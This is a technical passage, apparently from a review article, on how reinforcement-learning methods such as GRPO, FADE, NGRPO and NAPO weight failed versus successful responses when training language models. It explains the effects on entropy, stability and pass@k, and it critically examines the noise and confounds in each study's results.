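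### Turning the weight on failures up and down

Decugis and colleagues took the advantages of Dr. GRPO and divided those of failures by a constant, δ. A value below 1 gives failures more weight, and a value above 1 gives them less. For a group with two successes and six failures, the advantages are:

| δ | Each success | Each failure | Sum over the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.75 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
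| 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.125 | +0.75 |

Dividing by a constant changes the balance equally on every prompt, whereas moving the baseline changes it more on some prompts than on others.

They applied this to two models that they trained on competitive programming: Qwen2.5-7B, which had first learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model. Extra weight on successes made entropy collapse, and extra weight on failures made it rise. The paper's runs at 35 billion parameters varied only the weight on prompts of different difficulty.

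Decugis and colleagues attribute the collapse to the similarity of successful answers. In the model's internal representations, successful answers were 2.4 to 4.4 times as strongly correlated with each other as failed ones. Rewarding successes therefore keeps moving the model in the same few directions, while training on the more varied failures interrupts this narrowing.

The 7B runs used a δ of 0.3 or 0.5, which multiplies the weight of failures by 3.3 or 2. The 32B run used 0.8, which multiplies it by only 1.25. Decugis and colleagues reason that a smaller model's successes are lower quality and rely on a few brittle patterns, so the model needs more weight on failures to keep exploring.

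A constant extra weight on failures didn't clearly help even the 7B model. On 454 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the extra weight (δ = 0.5) gave a pass@1 of 35.7 percent and a pass@100 of 60.5 percent, against 37.4 and 62.5 percent with balanced weights. On AIME 2024, a mathematics test outside the reinforcement learning data, it raised pass@1 from 37.9 to 43.1 percent but lowered pass@100 from 81.4 to 79.2 percent, and the pass@1 scores had standard deviations of about 5 points. Across the runs, higher entropy went with less variety in the solutions, so a model can be uncertain about its next token without being able to solve the problem in more ways.

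### Why Adam turns extra failure weight into noise

With fresh samples, δ changes the size of a prompt's average update but not its direction. Decugis and colleagues therefore attribute the entropy changes to Adam.

The model's last layer has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the hidden state h, the vector that the rest of the network has computed, gives that token's logit. If token j doesn't occur in a batch, the gradient for its row is approximately

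gⱼ = −m πⱼ h̄

Here m is the sum of the advantages over all sampled tokens, πⱼ is the probability of token j, and h̄ is the average hidden state. When failures outweigh successes, m is negative and the update raises token j's logit.

In plain gradient descent, this rise in an unsampled token's logit is proportional to the token's probability, πⱼ. The logit of a token with a probability of one in 10,000 rises 100,000 times as much as that of a token with a probability of one in a billion, though both rises are tiny. Adam's rescaling cancels πⱼ, so both logits rise by about the same amount, as do those of nearly all the other unsampled tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary of 152,064. This shared rise adds noise because it doesn't depend on the prompt or on what distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With balanced weights, m is zero and the shared rise disappears.

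Small increases in the logits of unlikely tokens can matter if they accumulate. Suppose these tokens have a combined probability of 0.01 percent at each position, so a 1,000-token answer contains one of them about a tenth of the time. If their logits all rise by 4.6, their combined probability grows to about 1 percent, and an answer of the same length contains about ten of them.

The weights of the trained models fit this account. In the 7B model, about 97 percent of the total weight change was in the output layer with δ = 0.3, compared with less than 10 percent under balanced training. In the 32B model, the output layer's share was 4.0 percent with δ = 0.8 and 0.7 percent under balanced training. Decugis and colleagues conclude that the effect weakens with model size, but the 32B model was also trained with a much milder bias toward failures. Adam may not be the only cause, since the programming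 runs accepted responses up to 30 updates old, and the average updates are no longer exactly equal for such responses.

A trainer can also give failures extra weight by accident. Suppose four successes of 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of +0.5, and four failures of 2,000 tokens each have −0.5. The advantages sum to zero over responses, but to m = −2,000 over tokens. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a Python tool, then continued from one checkpoint in two ways. When every response had equal weight, the share of responses that hit the length limit stayed near 17 percent. When every token had equal weight, it rose from 19 to 45 percent within about 150 updates. However, giving responses equal weight means dividing each one's contribution by its length, which can bias the average update.

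### Start balanced, then watch entropy

Decugis and colleagues recommend starting with balanced weights and adding weight to failures only if entropy collapses. Their method, FADE, automates this by setting

δ = 1 + H − H*

where H is a running average of the policy's entropy and H* is a target, usually about half the starting entropy. FADE keeps δ between 0.3 and 1. With a target of 1.0, an entropy of 1.2 leaves the weights balanced, an entropy of 0.7 multiplies the weight of failures by 1.4, and an entropy of 0.3 or less multiplies it by 3.3.

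On the 7B model, FADE reached a pass@1 of 40.7 percent and a pass@100 of 68.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, against 37.4 and 62.5 for Dr. GRPO. Most of this gain probably comes from FADE's other component, which gives harder prompts more weight, since a method with a fixed preference for harder prompts and balanced outcomes reached 40.3 and 66.0. The entropy rule seems to matter for stability, because entropy collapsed when the researchers removed it.

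They also compared targets of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.3. The highest target changed the output layer in nearly the same lopsided way as a constant failure bias, yet it had the best pass@1 on AIME 2025, at 31.3 percent against 27.8 for the lowest target. The standard deviations were about 3 points, so this doesn't show that the highest target is better, but the result casts doubt on the idea that a lopsided output layer always harms the model.

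### When failures scatter the policy

On hard tasks, the danger may be too much entropy. *R3L* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) argues that when most attempts in a group fail, training takes probability away from many wrong actions with too few successes to direct it to the right ones, so the probability spreads over the vocabulary. The paper calls this "entropy collapse", although most researchers use that term for a fall in entropy.

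Their method raises the weight of successes. When rewards are 0 or 1, each success gets an advantage of 3, while failures keep their usual GRPO advantages. In a group with one success in eight, the success has a weight of 3 and the failures have a total weight of 2.65. In a group with seven successes, the successes have a total weight of 21 and the one failure has a weight of 2.65. The change is smallest in the groups that fail most, which are the groups the method is meant to help.

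R3L also has the model diagnose a failed attempt and try again from the point where it went wrong, which should make successes more common. The full method achieved relative improvements of 5 to 52 percent over its baselines on agent and mathematics tasks, but these results don't separate the effect of the new weights from that of the retries.

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so failures don't get more total weight just because they outnumber successes. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, found that entropy can still surge. They trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Entropy fell at first as the agents learned the required action format, then rose sharply, fell again and repeated the cycle.

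They explain the rise by the overlap between gradients. Let c be the average inner product between one response's gradient and the gradients of all the responses in its group. A small update changes the average log-probability of the group in proportion to

Σ Aⱼ cⱼ

where A is the advantage. If every response has the same c, the terms cancel. But suppose two successes with advantages of +1 have a c of 1, and two failures with advantages of −1 have a c of 1.5. The sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so the group as a whole becomes less likely, and the successes may lose probability along with the failures. Right and wrong attempts at agent tasks look very similar in the model's internal representations, which makes such overlap large. Just before an eruption, failures did overlap more strongly with the rest of their group than they did afterwards.

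As the likely responses lose probability, the model samples more varied ones. Because these overlap less, successes can gain probability again. The model then concentrates on those successes until its attempts become similar enough to start another eruption.

Some of the damage remains after entropy has fallen. During entropy eruptions, the models repeated more sentences and chose product attributes that weren't on the web page. If such a response still completed the task, the verifier marked it as a success, so training reinforced these errors too. In the worst run, the success rate of Llama 3.2-1B on WebShop fell to zero.

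Li and colleagues reduced the eruptions without changing the weight on failures. Alongside the model, they trained a small classifier to predict from the model's hidden states whether a response had succeeded, which forces the representations of successes and failures apart. This improved success rates in all 16 comparisons across four models, two training algorithms and the two tasks. Llama 3.2-1B's collapsed run recovered to 80 percent, and the other gains ranged from 1 to 14 points. So in these tasks, failures did harm mainly when the model couldn't tell them apart from successes.

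### A weight that can move both ways

FADE can't counter an eruption, because it never gives successes more weight than failures. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, propose a rule that can. It holds the weight on failures constant and sets the weight on successes to

w⁺ = w₀ × H / H₀

within fixed limits, where H₀ is the starting entropy and w₀ is a base weight. If entropy falls to half its starting value, successes get half the base weight. If entropy doubles, they get twice the base weight.

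The rule came from experiments with Qwen3-8B on open-ended medical questions. Such questions have no single right answer, so Zeng and colleagues scored each response on a continuous scale and counted it as a success if its score was at least its group's average. They then tried fixed weights. The table shows some of the results on one test set. Rouge-L measures how much a response's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer, and the reranker, a separate neural network, scores how close the two are in meaning.

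| Weight on successes | Weight on failures | Rouge-L | Reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.293 | 0.940 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.301 | 0.970 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.335 | 0.976 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.337 | 0.983 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.322 | 0.958 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.263 | 0.903 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.327 | 0.971 |

The model scored best when failures had five times the weight of successes. Raising the weight on failures to 5 to reach this ratio also produced the highest training reward, but the reward fluctuated heavily late in training.

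The five-to-one ratio may be unreliable. A success weight of 0.05 did much worse than both 0.1 and 0, which is hard to explain except as noise between runs. The table also omits the scores from a language model judge, which were higher for success-only training than for failure-only training (0.783 versus 0.544 on the other test set).

Zeng and colleagues report that their adaptive rule beat fixed weights on both diversity and stability. Like FADE, the rule shifts the balance toward failures when entropy is falling.

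### Which wrong tokens raise entropy?

The methods so far give every token in a response the same weight, but a penalty can raise or lower entropy depending on which token it falls on. In the earlier bandit example, the policy gave its three options probabilities of 60, 10 and 30 percent, for an entropy of 0.90. A failure on the 60 percent option raised entropy to 0.98. A failure on the 30 percent option lowered it to 0.62, because most of the lost probability went to the 60 percent option.

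Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model. They picked out the 20 percent of tokens with the highest or lowest probability and multiplied their advantages by 5 or by 0.2. Extra weight had these effects:

| Tokens with extra weight | In successes | In failures |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | Entropy fell faster | Entropy rose |
| Low probability | Entropy rose | Entropy fell |

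Sorting the tokens by entropy then gave an apparently contradictory result. Extra penalties at positions where the model was confident made entropy fall faster, although extra penalties on high-probability tokens had raised it. The likely explanation is that entropy is a property of the position, so the model can still write a low-probability token where its entropy is low. For example, where it gives one token a probability of 99 percent, it occasionally writes another with a probability of 1 percent. Penalizing the 1 percent token lowers its logit by 0.99 and makes the model more confident, while penalizing the 99 percent token lowers its logit by only 0.01. If failed answers contain many such low-probability tokens, the penalties on them could outweigh the rest.

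Tang and colleagues used these results to design a method that gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in successes and likely tokens in failures, then gradually removes the extra weight. For all three of their models, the method's average score on five tests was 3.3 to 4.6 points higher than DAPO's, though they again chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the test problems. Training collapsed when they kept the extra weight for too long.

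### Should failures count more where the model is uncertain?

Researchers disagree about whether to penalize failures more or less at positions where the model is uncertain. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for penalizing them more in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*. They prove that the information a token carries about the final mark is, on average, at most the entropy at its position. That limit is 1 bit where the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, but only 0.08 bits where the split is 99 to 1. Penalties at positions where the model is nearly certain should therefore teach it little.

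To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one kind of token at a time. Training on the uncertain tokens of failed answers converged about 1.5 times faster than training on the confident ones, and reached higher average accuracy on AIME 2024. Confident tokens were also less useful in successful answers, where training on them took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy as training on uncertain tokens, and made entropy collapse.

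The method they built on this result changes each token's advantage only slightly, by at most 10 percent with their settings, and they describe its performance as competitive with similar methods. Ordinary GRPO already favours uncertain positions, because the change in a sampled token's logit is proportional to one minus its probability. Averaged over the tokens the model might sample, that factor is 0.5 for an even split between two tokens and 0.02 for a 99 to 1 split.

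The bound is also an average, so it is a poor guide to rare but decisive tokens. Suppose an agent's decision to delete the backups depended on one token with a probability of one in 100,000. The entropy at that position would be about 0.0001, so a rule that favours uncertain positions would weaken the penalty where it was needed.

Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, argue for smaller penalties at uncertain positions. When many continuations are plausible, they reason, the one token that the model happened to sample is a poor guide to what went wrong. Their method leaves successes alone and multiplies the penalty at token t of a failure by

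wₜ = exp(−α Σ H̃ₛ)

where the sum runs over all tokens up to t, H̃ is entropy divided by its maximum possible value, and α is 0.5.

Because the sum only grows, this mostly reduces the penalty on tokens late in the answer. If entropy averages 0.3, the 200th token gets about 8 percent of its usual penalty, however confident the model was about it. The method also reduces the total weight on failures, so it can't isolate the effect of uncertainty.

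The results are also inconclusive. On 500 school mathematics problems, a model with 3 billion parameters finished at 84.6 percent with both this method and GRPO. A model half that size finished at 68.6 percent with this method and 66.0 with GRPO, but it trained for 180 steps instead of 150, and each score has a margin of error of about 4 points. Chawla and colleagues also report that their method reduced the variance of the larger model's training reward 3.6-fold. But their table gives the same GRPO variance for both models to three significant figures, which suggests a copying error. On the smaller model, their method had a higher variance than GRPO.

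A third proposal, by Wu and colleagues, protects high-probability tokens in failed answers by removing their penalty, whereas Tang and colleagues penalize these tokens more. In a comparison by Hu and colleagues, Wu's method scored 35.3 percent on five mathematics tests, against 36.3 for GRPO with the same number of samples, but 90.5 percent against 78.6 on familiar ALFWorld tasks. Wu's method also sampled one response per prompt instead of a group, so the protection may not explain the difference. Hu and colleagues' own method, without this protection, scored 38.0 percent on the mathematics tests and 98.3 percent on the ALFWorld tasks.

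The best evidence on uncertain tokens comes from He and colleagues, whose experiment changed only which tokens the model learned from, but it covers one model and a test with 30 problems. The proposals for confident tokens may suit different conditions. Penalizing confident tokens raises entropy, which helps a policy that is narrowing, while protecting them preserves routine steps that a policy might lose as its outputs become more scattered.

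### Does starting entropy matter?

The experiments give only indirect evidence about starting entropy, because models that differed in it also differed in other ways.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Starting models |
|---|---|---|
| Decugis and colleagues | Weight on failures | Two, of different sizes and training |
| Tang and colleagues | Kind of outcome; weight on tokens | Three, with different training |
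| Shi and colleagues | Weight on successes, along with retries | Not compared by entropy |
| Li and colleagues | Separation of successes from failures | Four, from two model families |
| Zeng and colleagues | Weight on successes and failures | One |
| He and colleagues | Which tokens the model learned from | One in the token experiment |
| Chawla and colleagues | Penalty after uncertain tokens | Two sizes of one model |

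Xu and Fang suspected that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's failures are more informative because the model starts with low entropy. But training on failures alone made the model worse, so low starting entropy isn't enough to make such training work.

A direct test of how entropy changes the value of failures would need versions of one model with different entropies but the same success rate on each prompt. The success rate has to stay fixed because a low-entropy model can be confidently right or confidently wrong. Raising the sampling temperature wouldn't work because it changes both the entropy and the success rate.

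## What changes when tasks are very hard or very easy?

Under GRPO, a failure changes the model only if another response in its group succeeded, so the success rate decides whether failures count at all. For a problem with success rate p, the probability that a group of G responses contains both outcomes is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

The two subtracted terms are the chances of an all-success group and an all-failure group. With eight responses per group, the chances are:

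| Success rate | All failures | All successes | Both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.3% | almost 0 | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | almost 0 | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.9 | almost 0 | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.99 | almost 0 | 92.3% | 7.7% |

*DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2 percent of groups contain both successes and failures when the success rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside that range the share falls quickly, and raising it by using larger groups takes many more responses. At a success rate of 0.01, a group needs 69 responses for an even chance of containing a success.

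*ThinkPrior* (2026) calls the remaining groups "silent" and uses the formula to measure how much a model can learn from a problem. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the squared advantages in a group add up to the same total whether one response succeeded or half of them did. Difficulty instead affects how often a group has any signal.

Silent groups, which give no training signal, are common in practice. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 35 percent of problems produced no right answer in training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The range of useful problems also shrinks as the model improves, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends tracking the share of silent groups from the first step. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that in safety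 training, a group gives no signal even if every response in it is unsafe.

### An imaginary success

Nan and colleagues get a signal from all-failure groups by adding an imaginary response with the maximum reward to every group before calculating the mean and the standard deviation. An all-failure group of eight then has eight rewards of 0 and one of 1. The mean is 1/9, the standard deviation is 0.31, and each failure gets an advantage of −0.35. Their method, NGRPO, changes the other groups too:

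| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO: success | GRPO: failure | NGRPO: success | NGRPO: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none | −0.35 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.87 | −0.53 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.89 | −1.12 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.35 | −2.83 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

In a group with one real success, the failures now have twice the total weight of the success. With seven successes, they have only 1.14 times as much. Since failures outweigh successes in every group that contains a failure, Nan and colleagues also clip penalties more tightly than rewards. The update stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen by 16 percent, but keeps raising it until it has risen by 24 percent.

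Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 18 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (60.0 percent) within 256 attempts when trained with NGRPO, compared with 16 (53.3 percent) when trained with GRPO. On the larger MATH test, the gain was 1.3 points with 256 attempts and 0.6 points with one. Some of the gain may come from the tighter clipping or the extra weight on failures in mixed groups.

The scaling seems to matter for stability. Nan and colleagues also tried fixed advantages of −1 for failures and 0.1 for successes, which penalize all-failure groups at full strength. One run with these values was stable, but another collapsed.

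### Penalizing uncertain openings

NGRPO gives every response in an all-failure group the same penalty. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between the failures. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps and compared failures on problems the model soon solved with failures on problems it didn't. The model had been more uncertain at the start of its failed answers to the problems it soon solved.

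They measure this with the exponential of the entropy at each token, which is roughly how many next tokens the model is choosing among. A response's score is the average of this value over the first fifth of the response, divided by the average over the whole response. In an all-failure group, their method, NAPO, rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and uses them as penalties, so the response with the most uncertain opening relative to the whole gets an advantage of −1 and the one with the least gets 0. Mixed groups keep their GRPO advantages.

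It may make sense to penalize most heavily the failures that resemble near-successes. Zhu, Liu and colleagues reason that a penalty changes little where the model is confident, but can redirect it where it still has alternatives. However, their evidence compares failures on different problems, while NAPO ranks failures on the same problem. Rescaling within each group removes the difference between problems, so failures on a hopeless problem get penalties as large as failures on one the model is about to solve.

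They then trained the model on the full collection those problems came from, where its initial success rate was below 20 percent. Math-Beyond is a benchmark designed to test whether training extends what a model can solve. The scores are percentages.

| Training | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@256 | Math-Beyond pass@1 | Math-Beyond pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 73.3 | 4.3 | 39.8 |
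| GRPO | 28.3 | 70.0 | 13.4 | 33.7 |
| Fixed weights | 15.2 | 56.7 | 5.9 | 30.9 |
| NAPO | 29.9 | 80.0 | 13.5 | 35.9 |

NAPO scored 10 points higher than GRPO on AIME 2024, which is equivalent to three of the 30 problems. But on Math-Beyond, NAPO solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than the untrained model. The fixed-weight method, which weighted successes half as much as failures, did much worse than GRPO.

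The clearest result comes from comparing NAPO with a uniform penalty. When every response in an all-failure group got an advantage of −0.1, AIME 2024 scores were lower than with NAPO by 17.5 points at pass@256 and 20 points at pass@1. The uniform penalty also did much worse than ordinary GRPO, which ignores these groups. The researchers repeated the evaluation four times but did not repeat the training, so part of the gap could be due to chance. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NAPO's results were mixed, and it did worse than GRPO on AIME 2025.

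### A controlled comparison

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) compared several remedies with ordinary group averages. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash to turn business problems, such as scheduling and routing, into programs that find the best solution. All four runs started from the same model and made 200 updates. One run replaced the group average with a baseline of 0.1 whenever every response failed, so that each failure got a penalty. Another inserted a stored success into each all-failure group. A third sampled fewer responses to problems that the model had solved on every attempt the last time it saw them, and more responses to the others.

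| Method | Best score | Final score | Final entropy | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group average | 50.0 | 48.0 | 0.044 | 2,729 |
| Penalty for all-failure groups | 47.2 | 44.4 | 0.132 | 6,247 |
| Stored success | 49.7 | 42.7 | 0.058 | 3,118 |
| Fewer samples on easy problems | 49.2 | 48.9 | 0.057 | 2,129 |

No remedy beat the ordinary average's best score, and the team kept the ordinary average in its final recipe. But the test is too noisy to rank the methods reliably. Before any training, the same model scored between 33.9 and 40.1 percent because of small numerical differences between runs. The ordinary run started at the top of that range and the penalty run at the bottom.

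The growth in entropy and length is harder to dismiss. The penalty helped at first: the penalized run reached 47.2 percent after 80 updates, when the ordinary run was at about 45.5 percent. Later the model became more uncertain and its answers more than doubled in length. The team suggests that a constant penalty keeps spreading out probability after the early gains have ended. Dividing each penalty by the length of the response also gives long failures a smaller penalty per token.

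### Can a failure help when no success is within reach?

The team's analysis also shows what a penalty on all-failure groups does on average. The chance that all G responses fail is (1 − p)ᴳ, so penalizing such groups lowers this chance and raises pass@G. With a constant penalty of size c and fresh samples, the average extra update is

c ∇pass@G = c G (1 − p)ᴳ⁻¹ ∇p

For groups of eight, the factor multiplying c∇p is 7.5 at a success rate of 0.01 and 0.06 at 0.5, so the penalty concentrates on hard problems, as intended. But ∇p is p times the mean score of a success, so it shrinks toward zero as successes become rarer, while the noise in the failures doesn't shrink.

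If successes and failures are equally noisy, it takes 81 failures to match one success at a success rate of 0.1, and about a million at 0.001. At the lower rate, a model that made a million attempts would also produce about a thousand successes, so its failures would add almost nothing to what it learned from the successes.

When the success rate is exactly zero, every response is a failure. Uniform penalties then produce an average update of zero, because the scores of all responses average to zero. Individual updates still change the model, but in random directions. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the "dead zone" because no amount of sampling gives GRPO a signal on them. A softmax always leaves some chance of success, but a chance of one in a billion is no better than zero in practice.

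Long tasks can easily reach such rates. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, consider a task with H steps, each of which the agent gets right with probability ε. The expected number of groups before the first success is at least

1 / (G εᴴ)

If the agent gets each step of a task right half the time, it needs about 128 groups of eight attempts to produce one success on a ten-step task, and about 131,000 groups on a 20-step task.

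The gains from NGRPO and NAPO are consistent with this because they appeared on problems that some model solved within 256 attempts. The untrained model already solved 22 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts. Zhu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their score may not identify useful failures when the model rarely comes close to a correct solution.

### Ranking the failures

Failures can still guide the model if they are scored on more than whether the final answer is correct. In the operations research project, a program that ran but gave the wrong answer scored 0, an unsolvable mathematical model scored −0.1, and a syntax error scored −0.15. Suppose seven programs in a group run and give wrong answers, and one has a syntax error. Each of the seven gets a positive advantage of 0.02, and the one with the syntax error gets −0.13.

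On the 93 hardest benchmark problems, these graded marks raised pass@1 from 25.5 to 34.4 percent and pass@8 from 47.3 to 49.5 percent. The much larger gain in pass@1 suggests the model mainly learned to avoid careless errors on problems it could already solve. Graded marks also make some wrong answers more likely, which helps only if programs that run are a step toward correct ones.

Yang, Cai and colleagues rank failed attempts by exploration instead. Their method applies only to groups in which every attempt failed, and it scores each attempt by the share of its steps that led to something the agent had not yet seen in that attempt. An agent that keeps opening the same drawer scores lower than one that searches the whole kitchen. The method improved results on ALFWorld, a household simulation, and WebShop, a shopping simulation, with the largest gains on hard tasks.

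The score doesn't seem to measure closeness to success, though. When the researchers resumed failed attempts from where they had ended, those with higher scores did only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant. The method probably helps by making the agent try more things, which makes a success more likely.

### Supplying the missing success

The simplest way to find a success is to sample more responses to the problems that lack one. Zhang and colleagues sample eight responses to each problem. If all eight fail, they sample two more at a time until one succeeds or the budget runs out. This increased the share of problems with at least one success by 26 percent. They also discard many surplus failures before the update. Their method used about 48 percent less computing than GRPO with the same sampling budget, with equal or slightly better accuracy.

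If more sampling doesn't produce a success, the model needs outside help. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the opening of a reference solution and lets it complete the rest, which turns many dead-zone problems into ones with both successes and failures. Cai and colleagues got similar results with a few dozen worked solutions from a teacher.

*When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher only for the part of the task where the agent went wrong. When every attempt fails, the teacher, a larger model, picks a point in one failed attempt and writes three short continuations from there. The agent then tries to finish the task three times from each. Training makes the agent more likely to produce the continuations that led to success, with more weight on those that did so more often. The teacher writes far less than it would for a full solution, since one of the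 models averaged about 84 turns per attempt at a software task.

The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs. Qwen3-8B had some preparatory training in the format of the task.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.2 | 53.2 |
| GRPO | 15.9 | 58.4 |
| Full teacher solutions when a group fails | 19.7 | 59.1 |
| Full teacher solutions before GRPO | 24.4 | 59.9 |
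| Short teacher segments when a group fails | 25.7 | 61.2 |

Every method that added successes beat GRPO, and the gains were much larger for the weaker model. Among tasks that Qwen3-8B initially failed, GRPO made 8.1 percent solvable, while the short segments made 18.9 percent solvable. The teacher also uses the failed attempt to see where help is needed. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) similarly gives a teacher information about what went wrong in all eight attempts.

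Supplying a model with successful solutions doesn't always teach it a general skill. In the operations research comparison, inserting stored successes raised the model's own success rate on a set of hard training problems from 4.4 to 37.8 percent. But its score on new problems fell from 49.7 to 42.7 percent over the last 50 updates, which suggests it was learning particular solutions. Worked examples did better as preparation for reinforcement learning. After training on 1,410 of them first, the model solved 51.6 percent of the hardest problems within eight attempts, compared with 44.1 percent without them, although the training schedules also differed.

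### When the model is always right

On very easy tasks, a group of attempts may contain few or no failures. A lone failure has more weight in a larger group, with an advantage of −7.9 in a group of 64 compared with −2.65 in a group of eight. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) warns that these rare, heavy penalties can make training unstable.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, asked whether a trainer can create the missing failures. They kept about 4,300 MATH problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. In each group of eight right answers, they replaced two with wrong solutions that the model wrote on request. They left the instruction to be wrong out of the training prompt, so the model learned from these solutions as if they were its ordinary mistakes. In such a group, each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure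 gets −1.73.

They compared this with other ways of creating a contrast. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Two wrong solutions written on request | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Right solutions continued toward a wrong answer | 30.29 | 37.31 |
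| Right solutions with the final answer changed | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| Three imaginary failures | 30.70 | 35.87 |

Changing only the final answer did more harm than good, probably because it penalizes correct reasoning. The imaginary failures, the reverse of NGRPO's imaginary success, give every right answer the same positive advantage. The model therefore trains only on successes, which almost eliminated the gain from GRPO on the larger model. These results suggest that a failure must contain mistakes of its own to be useful.

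The average gains of about 2.5 points were not uniform across tests or models. On the 4B model, nearly half of the gain came from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Ordinary GRPO lowered the GPQA score from 38.9 to 31.3 percent, while training with the requested failures raised it to 40.4, so part of the benefit came from avoiding that drop. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rose only from 24.97 to 25.63, and five of the eight scores fell.

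A model that solves a problem 90 percent of the time will still solve it eight times out of eight 43 percent of the time, so a perfect score doesn't mean the model has mastered the problem. Some problems with perfect scores must still have produced natural failures, which may explain why ordinary GRPO improved the 4B model at all. The method also helped when the model always solved only 40 percent of the training problems, raising the average from 37.97 to 39.78.

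Failures written on request are off-policy, since the model would rarely make these mistakes unprompted, so the usual argument that rare failures carry a strong signal doesn't directly apply to them. They may work by showing the model plausible errors that it still makes on harder problems.

### How much weight should hard problems get?

Most groups contain both outcomes when the success rate is between the extremes, but the trainer must still decide how much each problem counts. Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate. MaxRL, a method from 2026, maximizes the average of log p instead, which divides each problem's update by its success rate. Raising a success rate from 1 to 2 percent then counts as much as raising one from 40 to 80 percent. The logarithm can also be written as

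log p = −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ / k

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail, so MaxRL works on pass@k for every k at once.

Decugis and colleagues tested a milder rule that multiplies the Dr. GRPO advantages by a power of the failure rate. The table uses the first power and shows the total weight on successes in a group of eight, relative to an even split. Successes and failures have equal total weight under all four rules.

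| Right answers out of 8 | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO times failure rate | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

None of these rules can rescue an all-failure group, because it contains no success to weight.

Decugis and colleagues found that problems improve fastest when their success rate is near the one that the training method weights most. For Dr. GRPO that rate is 50 percent, so on a mostly hard training set it improves the easier problems and leaves the hardest behind. They describe a problem's new log-odds of success, ln(p/q), as the old log-odds multiplied by a stretch, plus a shift common to all problems. In training on software engineering, they measured a stretch of 1.23 for Dr. GRPO. With that stretch and a shift of 1, a problem with a success rate of 50 percent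 would rise to 73 percent, while one at 1 percent would stay at about 1 percent. Without the stretch, the harder problem would rise to 2.7 percent.

This affects how much a model gains from extra attempts. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ. On SWE-bench Verified, b was 0.39 for the starting model, and Dr. GRPO reduced it to 0.34. Making 100 times as many attempts cuts the unsolved share about sixfold when b is 0.39, but less than fivefold when b is 0.34. The milder rule kept b at 0.39, and MaxRL kept it at 0.37.

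Giving the most weight to the hardest problems is still not the best choice. Their updates rest on very few successes, and later in training many of the problems that remain unsolved have faulty tests or are too hard for the model. On LiveCodeBench, the best pass@100 came from rules that gave the most weight to problems with success rates between 0.25 and 0.4. This range is below 0.5, the rate at which the marks carry the most information, but well above the rates at which every attempt fails in most groups.

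The best range also moves during training. FADE, Decugis and colleagues' method for adjusting failure weights by entropy, gives the most weight to problems whose success rate is near the current average. When that average is 25 percent, it gives the most weight to fairly hard problems, and at 50 percent it weights problems as Dr. GRPO does.

A model can still improve on problems outside the favoured range by training on the others. In the software engineering runs, pass@1 rose from 44 to 77 percent on tasks that the model had never trained on, and from 44 to 74 percent on those it had. The model may therefore learn to solve a problem it has always failed by training on successes and failures from other problems.

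## Which failures are worth learning from?

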